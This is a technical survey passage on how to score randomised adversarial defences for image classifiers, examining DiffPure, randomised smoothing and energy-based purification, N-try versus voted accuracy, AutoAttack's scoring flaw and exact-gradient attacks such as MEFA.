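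- $N$-try accuracy is the average of $p^N$. The attacker submits the same image $N$ times and wins if any answer is wrong. The draws are independent, so the chance that all $N$ answers are right is $p$ multiplied by itself $N$ times.

The table shows how far apart the scores can be for three imaginary defences. The voted column assumes enough draws to settle every vote.

| Values of $p$ | One try | Voted | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
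|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every image | 95% | 100% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 1 on 95% of images, 0 on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.6 on every image | 60% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

A classifier can have 95% one-try accuracy because it labels every image correctly with probability $p = 0.95$, or because it always mislabels the same 5% of images. In the first case, an attacker needs 20 tries on average to get a wrong label on any given image, and 14 tries give a better than even chance. In the second case, trying again gains nothing.

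A defence with one-try accuracy $\mu$ has an $N$-try accuracy between $\mu^N$ and $\mu$. The lower bound holds because the average of $p^N$ is at least the $N$th power of the average of $p$ (Jensen's inequality). A defence with a published one-try accuracy of 95% could therefore have a ten-try accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

Real defences fall between these extremes. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, purifies images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran it ten times on each of a set of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It was right on 90.98% of runs, but it was right all ten times on only 76.56% of the images. If $p$ had been the same for every image, that second figure would have been 39%. Under attack, it classified 46.3% of the images correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

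### Which attacker each score describes

One-try accuracy is a suitable measure when an attacker has only one chance, for instance because a failed attempt would alert a guard. It is also suitable when an operator cares about the share of attacks that succeed and can tolerate a few successes.

$N$-try accuracy suits cases where an attacker loses little by failing and needs only one success. Wang and colleagues give the example of logging in to an account. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, note that $N$-try tests typically allow ten tries, on the assumption that the system then blocks the attacker. But filters for spam, phishing or child-abuse images, they point out, often keep no record of earlier attempts, so the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. As $N$ grows, $p^N$ shrinks towards zero for every $p$ below 1, so the only images that stay safe are those the defence never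 gets wrong.

Taking a vote changes the defence more than it changes the attacker, so voted accuracy is the right score when the operator makes many draws and takes a vote before answering. Someone who deploys a single draw but publishes the voted figure could claim 100% for the defence in the last row of the table, even though it gives a wrong answer 40% of the time. DiffPure usually purifies each image once, and Kassis and colleagues propose replacing this with a majority vote.

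In the slides for *DiffBreak*, Kassis argues that scoring a single purification overstates robustness and that taking the worst of $N$ purifications understates it. Neither criticism holds for every use. If attackers can resubmit, the worst of $N$ reflects what the operator will face. If they can't, the average result of a single try is a fair score, as long as the tester estimates it from enough draws.

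### Submitting the same image again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who tries repeatedly. They call the weakness to repeated tries the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker needs only the label and does not optimise anything between tries.

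Lucas and colleagues compare a randomised classifier with its fixed-seed version, whose random numbers are $d$. Let $q$ be 1 if the fixed-seed version labels an image correctly and 0 otherwise. They state that $p^N\le q$ is guaranteed for each image, which is incorrect. Suppose $p=0.7$ and $N=10$. There is a 30% chance that the chosen seed gets this image wrong, which makes $q=0$, but the randomised version still has a 2.8% chance of labelling it correctly all ten times.

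The inequality does hold on average. If the tester picks the seed at random, the expected value of $q$ for an image is exactly $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p^N\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[p]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x,d}[q].$$

The right-hand side averages over seeds as well as images. A single seed can be unlucky across a whole test set, because every image receives the same noise. For $N \ge 2$, the inequality is strict whenever some images have $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

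Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over $n$ noisy copies. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and classified every copy once. For each value of $n$, they shuffled the 100,000 labels, divided them into groups of $n$ and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. With $n=100$, the setting in the original work on smoothing, this gave 1,000 predictions per image. The share of correct predictions estimates $p$, and raising it to the power $N$ gives the chance of surviving $N$ tries. The fixed-seed version needed only one prediction per image.

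Accuracy fell with every additional try for randomised smoothing and stayed level for the fixed-seed version. Randomised smoothing scored lower for robustness than the fixed-seed version at every $n$ tested, including 100. The images had no adversarial changes, so the repeated tries caused all the losses.

Voting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If an image has two plausible labels and the underlying classifier is right on 60% of noisy copies, a vote over 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. Voting raises the chance of being right on all of fifty tries from practically nothing to a little over a third. If the classifier is right on only 52% of copies, the vote is right about 66% of the time, and fifty tries will almost certainly produce an error. Answers for images near the boundary between two labels stay unstable unless the number of copies is very large.

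The flat line for the fixed-seed version makes it look somewhat better than it is. A persistent attacker would send different images rather than repeat one that always gets the same answer, and this experiment did not measure how well that works.

### Fixed-seed versions of three defences

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attack. They used the published code for three defences, made a fixed-seed version of each, and attacked both the random and fixed-seed versions with the same kind of PGD attack as the original evaluations.

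Randomised smoothing had the same robust accuracy with a fixed seed as with fresh noise once the vote included about five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's measured robustness comes from combining several predictions near the original image, and that it does not matter whether the noise changes between predictions. However, fixing the seed invalidates smoothing's mathematical certificate, because the proof needs fresh noise.

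The next defence, by Grathwohl and colleagues, uses an energy-based model, which scores how plausible an image is. It purifies an image by adding noise and then adjusting the image towards a better score. With one, two or five purification processes running in parallel, and at four attack distances, the random and fixed-seed versions gave almost identical results. This is weak evidence about randomness in general, because the defence may have had little robustness to begin with. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, tested the model with ten purification steps and an attack limit of 8/255. It kept 12.55% accuracy against an attack that did not even account for the purification.

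DiffPure was the only one of the three where fixing the seed made a clear difference. Lucas and colleagues also tested versions that cycle through a short list of seeds, using the next one for each prediction. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Seeds in the cycle | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time (the original) | 88% |

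The fixed-seed version's figure was 76% of the original's, and Lucas and colleagues infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

### Why the DiffPure figures do not settle the question

The 21-point gap between one seed and fresh noise has two possible explanations. Randomness may give real protection, because an image that fools the classifier under one noise pattern often fails under another, or the attack may be failing because the gradient keeps changing between steps. The same ambiguity remains with two seeds, even though an attacker who knows both can compute the exact average gradient, without sampling error, using twice the usual computation. Robust accuracy alone does not show whether the rise from 67% to 83% occurred because few images fool both versions at once or because the attack was stepping back and forth between them.

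The attack was probably failing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 89.26%, so an attack that leaves 88% has barely lowered it. DiffPure's inventors claimed only 70.64% under attack, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned even that figure, because the gradients were computed with a method that depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. With exact gradients and ten draws per step, Liu and colleagues reduced the randomised version's accuracy to 55.96%.

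The 55.96% figure also casts doubt on the 67% for the fixed-seed version. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then for any image,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{x'}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x';r)=y\big]\Big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(x';r)=y\big]\Big].$$

On the left, the attacker knows the random draw and chooses the best image for it, while on the right the attacker must choose one image before the draw. Knowing the draw can only help the attacker. So, averaged over seeds, a fixed-seed version whose seed the attacker knows cannot be more robust than the randomised version is in one try. If an attack brings the randomised version down to 56%, the fixed-seed version's true figure must be 56% or lower, which makes 67% at least 11 points too high. This assumes that the two teams tested comparable models at the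 same limit and that the one seed was typical.

Liu and colleagues ran much the same comparison with better gradients and reached the opposite conclusion, that randomness is the main source of DiffPure's resistance to attack. They built two variants of DiffPure and gave the attacker all the random numbers the defence would use. Both variants lost most of their robustness.

The two teams also disagree about where DiffPure's randomness comes from. Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as its only random component, but the standard denoising process adds fresh noise at every step. Liu and colleagues' variant with noise at every step kept a good part of its original robustness against an attacker who knew only the initial noise. A fixed-seed version is deterministic only if the seed also controls the later noise.

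Lucas and colleagues' comparison shows that, at least for smoothing and the energy-based model, a defence with no fresh randomness can score nearly as well as the original under the same attack. It also shows that reusing as few as two or three noise patterns was enough to frustrate the attack on DiffPure. It cannot show what share of DiffPure's true robustness comes from denoising, because neither the 67% nor the 88% is close to the true value.

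### A grid search around the image

Lucas and colleagues point out that a deterministic version also lets a tester search for adversarial examples by brute force. A full search is impossible in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so their method, Subspace Grid-sweep, searches a slice of one to six dimensions. It picks that many perpendicular directions, divides each into evenly spaced points and classifies every combination within the allowed distance. They used 1,001 points when searching one direction, and nine points along each direction when searching six, which gives up to 531,441 combinations.

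The tester also classifies the same number of random points in the slice and runs PGD inside it. If the grid contains adversarial examples for images where PGD finds none, something is probably masking the gradients. The method needs a deterministic classifier, because a randomised one would make some mistakes by chance across half a million queries.

They tried it on k-winners-take-all, the defence with a discontinuous activation function. Other researchers had already broken this defence, which is deterministic to begin with. The searches could change each image by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.5, so the squared changes to all its colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could add up to at most 0.25. The table shows the share of vulnerable images each search found, where an image is vulnerable if at least one of the searches fooled the network on it.

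| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts missed none of the vulnerable images on the undefended network, but it missed 14% of them on k-winners-take-all, where a single start missed 37%. The gap between PGD and the grid was widest in six dimensions, where the grid found every vulnerable image and PGD with 20 starts found 83% of them.

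The percentages compare the searches and are not robust accuracies. A six-dimensional slice leaves out nearly all the changes an attacker could make, so a defence may still be weak even if no search finds anything. The method is a useful check for gradient masking, and it detected a known case in this trial. Lucas and colleagues did not run it on the fixed-seed versions of their three randomised defences, where it could have helped explain the DiffPure gap.

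### AutoAttack and the single wrong answer

AutoAttack has a separate mode for randomised defences, which runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks and averages each gradient over 20 draws. Like the standard mode, it counts a single wrong answer as a success, and Liu and colleagues found that this also makes it choose worse adversarial examples. The program removes an image from the list after the first wrong answer, so later attacks never search for a better adversarial example.

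Suppose a defence classifies an untouched image correctly 90% of the time. One time in ten, the attack program's first check returns a wrong label, and the program keeps the original image as its adversarial example. It then skips the search, which might have found an altered version that the defence classifies correctly only 10% of the time. When the tester classifies the saved image again, the defence is right 90% of the time.

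The flaw can push the score in either direction. AutoAttack's running count underestimates accuracy because it includes chance errors, while retesting the saved images overestimates it because many of them are barely adversarial. Both effects appear in Sitawarin and colleagues' results for their random-transformation defence on Imagenette. AutoAttack's random mode reduced accuracy to 83.83% by its running count. When they reclassified the saved images, accuracy was 88.62%, almost the same as on clean images.

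In the original AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein tested randomised defences by choosing the best attack on each image by its average performance over five runs. They left out the FAB attack, which stops at or very near the boundary between two labels, where a small random variation can undo the change of label. They concluded that AutoAttack suits randomised defences, but the program makes a single check instead of following the five-run procedure.

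Liu and colleagues fix this by classifying every candidate 20 times and keeping the one that is classified correctly least often. They compared the two versions on DiffPure and on their own two variants of it, one using DDPM and the other DDIM. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, with ordinary PGD and EOT for comparison.

| Defence | AutoAttack, random mode | After the repair | PGD, 20 steps with 10 draws each |
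|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM variant | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM variant | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The repair lowered the scores by 6 to 11 percentage points, and by 0.6 to 6.5 points under an $\ell_2$ limit. However, the repaired program took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM variant, five times as long as PGD with EOT.

Twenty draws is also a small sample for choosing between candidate images. If the defence is right half the time on each of several images, the estimates from 20 draws will typically be off by 11 percentage points, and the lowest estimate will tend to be too low. The tester should therefore use the 20 draws only to choose the image, then score it with new draws.

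AutoAttack's official code had not incorporated the repair by August 2025. LYMDLUT (2024), a GitHub user on Liu and colleagues' project, submitted it to the maintainers, asked for a review in March 2024 and wrote again that October. An Ecosyste.ms record from 11 August 2025 shows the official repository still at the version that Liu and colleagues identify as flawed. Another GitHub user, Buntender, has published a separate corrected copy, *AutoAttackFix*. Anyone who reports a score from the random mode should therefore say which copy produced it.

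### Scoring the averaged classifier

Hill and colleagues had raised the problem of chance errors in 2020 and proposed a stricter test of success. Let $T(x)$ be the image after random purification and $f$ the classifier's raw class scores. They define a new classifier

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

which averages the scores over all possible purifications and returns the label with the highest average. $F$ is deterministic even though $T$ is random, so an image either fools it or does not. Nobody can compute $F$ exactly, but the average over $H$ purifications comes as close as the tester likes when $H$ is large.

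Hill and colleagues argue that a fair test must attack $F$, and that an attack succeeds only when $H is large enough to show that $F$ itself is wrong. Earlier tests judged success on a single draw or on the 10 to 30 draws used for the gradient. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label changed from one average to the next when each average used about ten draws, but was consistently right when each used about 150.

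Their procedure checks for success in two stages to save computation. At every step, the attack averages 15 purifications to compute a gradient and a provisional label. If that label is wrong, the program averages 150 purifications and records a success only if the resulting label is also wrong.

The second check matters because a long attack offers many opportunities for a wrong answer by luck. Hill and colleagues ran 50 steps from each of five starting points, or 250 tries per image. If each try had an independent 1% chance of a wrong answer by luck, 92% of images would fail at least once. A test that stops at the first error therefore gives something close to a 250-try score, even if the paper reports it as a one-try score. Even with 150 draws, Hill and colleagues suspected that leftover randomness caused some of the successes in attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

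By this standard, Hill and colleagues' own energy-based defence kept 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 84.12% on clean images. They used BPDA with the identity function, which they considered the strongest known attack on such defences. It does not use the full gradient, so the 54.90% may still be too high.

Averaging scores and voting can give different answers. Suppose nine draws put the right label 1 point ahead of a wrong one, and a tenth puts the wrong label 20 points ahead. The right label wins the vote nine to one, but the wrong label has the higher average. A tester therefore has to combine the draws exactly as the deployed system does.

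The averaged classifier $F$ is a good way to test whether an image is truly adversarial, and much better than AutoAttack's single check. But its score applies to a working system only to the extent that the operator deploys something close to $F$. Each of Hill and colleagues' purifications takes 1,500 steps, so one prediction with 150 purifications takes 225,000 steps. An operator who cuts this to a single purification does not get the robustness of $F$. Even with 150, images near a boundary can change label from one prediction to the next, and an attacker who is allowed to resubmit images can exploit this.

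### What to report

Testers should report a robustness figure for a randomised defence with the number of draws behind each prediction and the way the system combines them. Both should be the same in the test as in use. If it is unclear what an operator will deploy, the tester can give two figures. For example, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports results for one purification and for 50.

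The report should also say how many times the attacker may submit the same image, what stops them after that, and how accurate the defence is on clean images given the same number of tries. Without that clean accuracy, a reader will blame the attack for errors that the defence makes anyway. DiffPure, for example, failed at least once in ten tries on a quarter of clean images.

The final score should come from fresh draws that played no part in the attack, with several repeats per image. If there are $S$ images and $m$ fresh predictions for each, the standard error of one-try accuracy is

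$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{S}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{mS}}.$$

The first term reflects the choice of images, and the second reflects the defence's randomness. With 1,000 images, a one-try accuracy of 56% and one prediction per image, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.1 percentage points either way. If every image has $p=0.56$, making 20 predictions per image narrows this to 0.7 points. If the defence is always right on some images and always wrong on the others, extra predictions don't narrow the interval, and only more images will. The interval covers one set of altered images, so the tester should also rerun the attack, if computing resources allow, to see how much the attack's own random choices affect the result.

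Wang and colleagues prove that $N$-try accuracy can be estimated without bias only with at least $N$ predictions per image. With fewer, the natural estimate, the observed share of correct answers raised to the power $N$, is too high on average. With one prediction per image, the observed share is 0 or 1, so raising it to any power leaves it unchanged. For the defence with $p=0.95$ everywhere, a tester would then report a ten-try accuracy of 95% instead of 60%.

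With more than $N$ predictions, an unbiased estimate of $N$-try accuracy is the share of all groups of $N$ predictions that contain no error. If 95 of 100 predictions are right, this gives a ten-try accuracy of 58.4%, slightly below the 59.9% from $0.95^{10}$.

A defence can also classify a single image correctly on every trial and still be unreliable on that image. With $p=0.97$, it has about a 5% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row, so 100 correct answers do not rule out that value of $p$ at the usual 95% level. Over fifty tries, its chance of getting all of them right is only 22%.

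## Diffusion purification and its falling robustness figures

Nie and colleagues reported in 2022 that DiffPure, a defence that needs no adversarial training, had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later evaluations lowered the figure to about 42%. Most of the fall came from better gradients. More averaging and changes in how testers score the attacked images contributed less.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

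DiffPure places a diffusion model in front of its classifier. The model takes 1,000 small steps to turn pure noise into an image, but on CIFAR-10 DiffPure uses only the last 100. It adds as much noise to the input image as a generated image would still contain with 100 steps left, and the model then removes it.

Adding the noise takes a single operation:

$$x_{100}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{100}}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{100}}\;\epsilon.$$

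Here $x$ is the incoming image, $\epsilon$ is fresh normally distributed noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number set in advance that falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. With the usual settings, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1, or about 41 of the 255 levels. The deer photograph's colour value of 120 stays near 120 on average, but about one time in three it lands below 80 or above 161. The attacker's change of at most 8 is small by comparison.

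A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then estimates the noise in the image, and DiffPure removes a little of it at each step:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z_t,$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. The last term adds a small amount of new noise $z_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. This procedure is called DDPM sampling. A variant, DDIM sampling, leaves out the new noise and can take fewer, larger steps. After the last step, the classifier labels the cleaned image.

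Nie and colleagues argued that the added noise makes attacked and clean images harder to tell apart, so a model that has learned only clean images will restore a clean one. More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *ADBM*, using five DDIM steps. Raising the noise level from diffusion step 100 to step 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

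### Why the gradient is hard to compute

DiffPure draws new noise for all 3,072 colour values at nearly every denoising step, so each prediction uses about 300,000 random numbers. An attacker therefore needs EOT. Li and colleagues point out that a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step calls the denoising network 400,000 times for a single image.

Memory is the other obstacle. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, stores the internal results of every network call until it has worked back through them, so its memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports that only 20 steps fit into 40 gigabytes, while DiffPure uses 100.

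Testers have dealt with the memory problem in four ways:

- BPDA, with the identity function as its substitute, avoids computing a gradient through the purification. As *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, this assumes that purification returns something close to the clean image.
- The adjoint method treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation to obtain the gradient, which takes little memory. It is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Nie and colleagues used this method.
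- A surrogate process replaces the 100 denoising steps with about 20 larger ones during the attack, which is few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Lee and Kim proposed it.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only the image between steps and recomputes everything else when needed. It gives the exact gradient but takes longer.

### How the figure fell

The table lists robustness figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. "Larger classifier" means a network with 70 layers instead of 28. The last two rows come from Du, Hill and Cai's *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, published in May 2026.

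| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient method | EOT samples | Steps | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original claim | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | Default | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 20 | 200 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 20 | 100 | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 200 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, larger classifier | PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 200 | 51.13% |
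| Liu and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 1 | 20 | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 10 | 20 | 55.96% |
| Li and colleagues, larger classifier | PGD | Exact | 20 | 200 | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, scored on 1 draw | PGD | Exact | 20 | 100 | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues, scored on 50 draws | PGD | Exact | 20 | 100 | 41.76% |

The largest drop in robust accuracy came from better gradients. Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with their surrogate, keeping the attack, the number of steps and the number of samples the same, and robust accuracy fell by 27.54 points. Coarser surrogates were less effective, leaving robust accuracy at 50.12% with about ten denoising steps instead of 20, and at 62.93% with about four.

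Lee and Kim also tested a version of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising and takes only ten steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Its robust accuracy was 70.47% when the attack used the adjoint method and 35.96% when it used the exact gradient. Both attacks were run against the same defence with the same randomness, so the gap shows how inaccurate the adjoint gradients were.

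Robust accuracy also depended on the attack. With surrogate gradients, it was 16.76 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack. Some of this gap probably comes from scoring, because AutoAttack's random mode stops working on an image after one chance error, and some may come from PGD's extra steps. But switching to PGD alone would not have exposed the problem, since robust accuracy under PGD with adjoint gradients was 74.38%, higher than the original claim.

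Li and colleagues replaced the surrogate with exact gradients. For the larger classifier, with the same number of steps and samples, this lowered the robustness figure from 51.13% to 45.83%. They then tested whether more computation would lower it further. Doubling the samples to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%. Both differences from 45.83% were within the variation between runs.

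Averaging over more samples per step helps an attack that starts with too few. In Liu and colleagues' tests, going from one sample per step to ten lowered the robustness figure by 13 points. Chen and colleagues used checkpointing to get exact gradients in 2023, but their attack still left DiffPure with 53.52% robustness, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few steps or samples.

Two differences in the test setup are enough to account for the whole final drop, from 45.83% to 41.76%, so it does not show that the attack improved. Du and colleagues attacked the smaller classifier, which was 4.3 points less robust than the larger one in Lee and Kim's tests. Scoring on 50 draws instead of one lowered the figure by another 1.8 points.

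BPDA did worst of all, leaving DiffPure with 81.40% in Li and colleagues' tests. It can also hide the effect of a design choice. GDMP, a relative of DiffPure, steers the denoising so that the result stays similar to the incoming image. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity, mean squared error and SSIM, and with the steering switched off:

| Steering | Under BPDA | Under PGD with surrogate gradients |
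|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Steering pulls the output back towards the attacked image and removes most of the protection, but a developer who relied on BPDA would conclude that it makes no difference to robustness.

### Exact gradients in little memory

Du and colleagues' attack, MEFA, runs the whole purification once and saves the image and the noise at every step, but none of the network's internal results. It then works backwards. It takes the last saved image, repeats that one step with the same noise, computes the step's gradient and discards the internal results before moving to the step before it. The chain rule joins the pieces:

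$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

The graphics card therefore holds the internal results of only one step at a time, however long the purification is. The saved images and noise take up more space as the number of steps grows, but for DiffPure they total only about 2.5 megabytes per purification at ordinary precision. The running time roughly doubles. In a test on another defence, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while MEFA's memory use stayed level up to 1,500.

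Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues had already used checkpointing on DiffPure, so MEFA's gradients are not new for this defence. Du and colleagues add a direct comparison of running times. On the same hardware, MEFA took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint method 23 and the surrogate 4. The adjoint method was both slower and less accurate than MEFA, and only the surrogate saved much time.

MEFA reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22% on 100 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a standard ResNet-50 classifier. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%.

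The method made a much bigger difference to Hill and colleagues' energy-based defence, which had kept 54.90% accuracy under BPDA. Hill also co-wrote MEFA. Each purification step follows the gradient of a network, so an exact attack needs that network's second derivatives. The original network's activation function is made of straight-line segments, so these derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Du and colleagues therefore trained a version with a smooth activation function, which kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. The 6.08% applies only to the retrained version, but the original's 54.90% is no longer good evidence of robustness.

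### Scoring the same images again

MEFA saves the attacked images and scores them in a separate program, so a tester can change the number of purification draws without repeating the attack. For DiffPure, the attack took nine days per experiment. The scoring program approximates Hill and colleagues' averaged classifier.

Du and colleagues tried 1, 30 and 50 draws in three trials on the same 60 images:

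| Draws per image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 54.44% |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 57.78% |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% |

With one draw, the trials differed by as much as ten points, and with 50 draws, by just over three. The means are about 15 points higher than the result on the full set of 510 images, a larger gap than picking 60 images at random would usually produce. The experiment is therefore useful for showing how much scores vary, but not for estimating DiffPure's robustness.

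Averaging over more draws can raise or lower robust accuracy, because it strengthens whichever answer most draws give, right or wrong. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, going from one draw to 50 lowered robust accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76%. Under a weaker attack, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the same change raised it from 70.00% to 77.65%.

Re-scoring also changed the result for an earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023). The attack maximises $L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda L_{\text{dev}}$, where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{dev}}$ pushes the partly denoised images away from their normal course, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{dev}}$. It handles the denoising in segments to save memory. Kang and colleagues reported that it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%.

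Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and re-scored its images with fresh random draws. DiffPure labelled 55.49% of the images correctly with one draw and 61.57% with 50. The original figure was 46.88%, but the comparison is rough because that figure came from a different set of images. Du and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the attack reporting success at the first wrong answer, which also counts chance errors. The six-point rise between one draw and 50 shows that testing with one draw can understate the robustness of a system that averages 50.

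The adjoint attack looked even weaker. After re-scoring on 50 draws, DiffPure's accuracy on the attack's images was 91.67%, hardly below the clean accuracy of 93.33%, though the sample was small. These results show that the attacks were weaker than their reported scores implied, not that DiffPure is stronger than the table suggests, since MEFA's own images still fooled it after re-scoring.

### The case for the defence

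Liu and colleagues attribute most of DiffPure's robustness to randomness, because their two variants lost most of their robustness once the attacker knew the random draws. The DDIM variant adds noise only at the start, and an attacker who knew that noise could remove almost all of its robustness.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around an image. An attacker who knows the random draws can find a direction in which the loss rises steeply. The average gradient points in a different direction, along which the loss rises much more slowly. Adversarial training, by contrast, makes the loss fairly flat in every direction. They conclude that these defences mostly keep the attacker from finding the worst direction and may do little to remove the attack from the image. This supports the claim that DiffPure is robust but contradicts the reason Nie and colleagues gave for it.

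In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) estimate the clean image at every denoising step and add entirely new noise to it, instead of keeping part of the old noise. Robust accuracy kept rising as they increased the share of new noise from none, which is DDIM, to all of it. They report that their full defence beats earlier ones by more than 20 points under strong attack. But more noise also makes an attacker's gradients less accurate, so robust accuracy could have risen because the attack got weaker. To check, a tester would have to increase the number of EOT samples along with the noise until robust accuracy stopped falling.

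Other results suggest that randomness during denoising adds only a little robustness. Li and colleagues found 45.83% robust accuracy with DDPM, which adds noise at each of 100 steps, and 41.21% with DDIM, which adds none after the initial noise. DDIM with a single step reached 41.41%. In Lee and Kim's tests with five denoising steps, DDPM scored 44.77% and DDIM 37.15% at the usual noise level, but with twice as many noising steps DDIM scored slightly higher, at 51.29% to DDPM's 50.43%. All these comparisons keep the initial noise, so they don't show how much it contributes.

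A stronger argument for purification is that it protects against kinds of change it was not trained to resist. Li and colleagues compared DiffPure, using five DDIM steps, with a leading classifier adversarially trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They attacked DiffPure with PGD and EOT, and the adversarially trained classifier with AutoAttack. The $\ell_1$ distance in the table is the sum of all the changes to colour values.

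| Limit on the attack | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 42.2% | 70.72% |
| $\ell_1$, 12 | 44.3% | 8.48% |
| $\ell_2$, 1 | 60.8% | 28.98% |

Adversarial training is much better if the operator knows which kind of attack to expect. Otherwise, DiffPure has the higher average, 49.1% compared with 36.06%. When Lee and Kim combined the two by putting diffusion purification in front of an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

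Purification also does well against black-box attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three query-based attacks and one that reused adversarial examples made for an undefended network. DiffPure kept between 91% and 93% accuracy against each of them, compared with 93.93% on clean images, while the best adversarially trained classifier fell to 67.23% under Square Attack. But the attacks used no knowledge of the purifier, and random outputs hinder query-based searches even when adversarial examples exist. Under white-box PGD with EOT, Lee and Kim measured 34.30% accuracy on the same dataset for DiffPure set to add less noise.

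Researchers have also improved the purifier. ADBM, Li and colleagues' defence, retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones. Under the same attack at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Lee and Kim reached 55.82% with the smaller classifier by purifying each image eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and averaging ten such runs. They tested this defence with the strongest of six surrogate attacks but did not use exact gradients. When Li and colleagues used exact gradients against DiffPure, its robust accuracy fell by another five points, so 55.82% may be too high.

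### How much robustness is left

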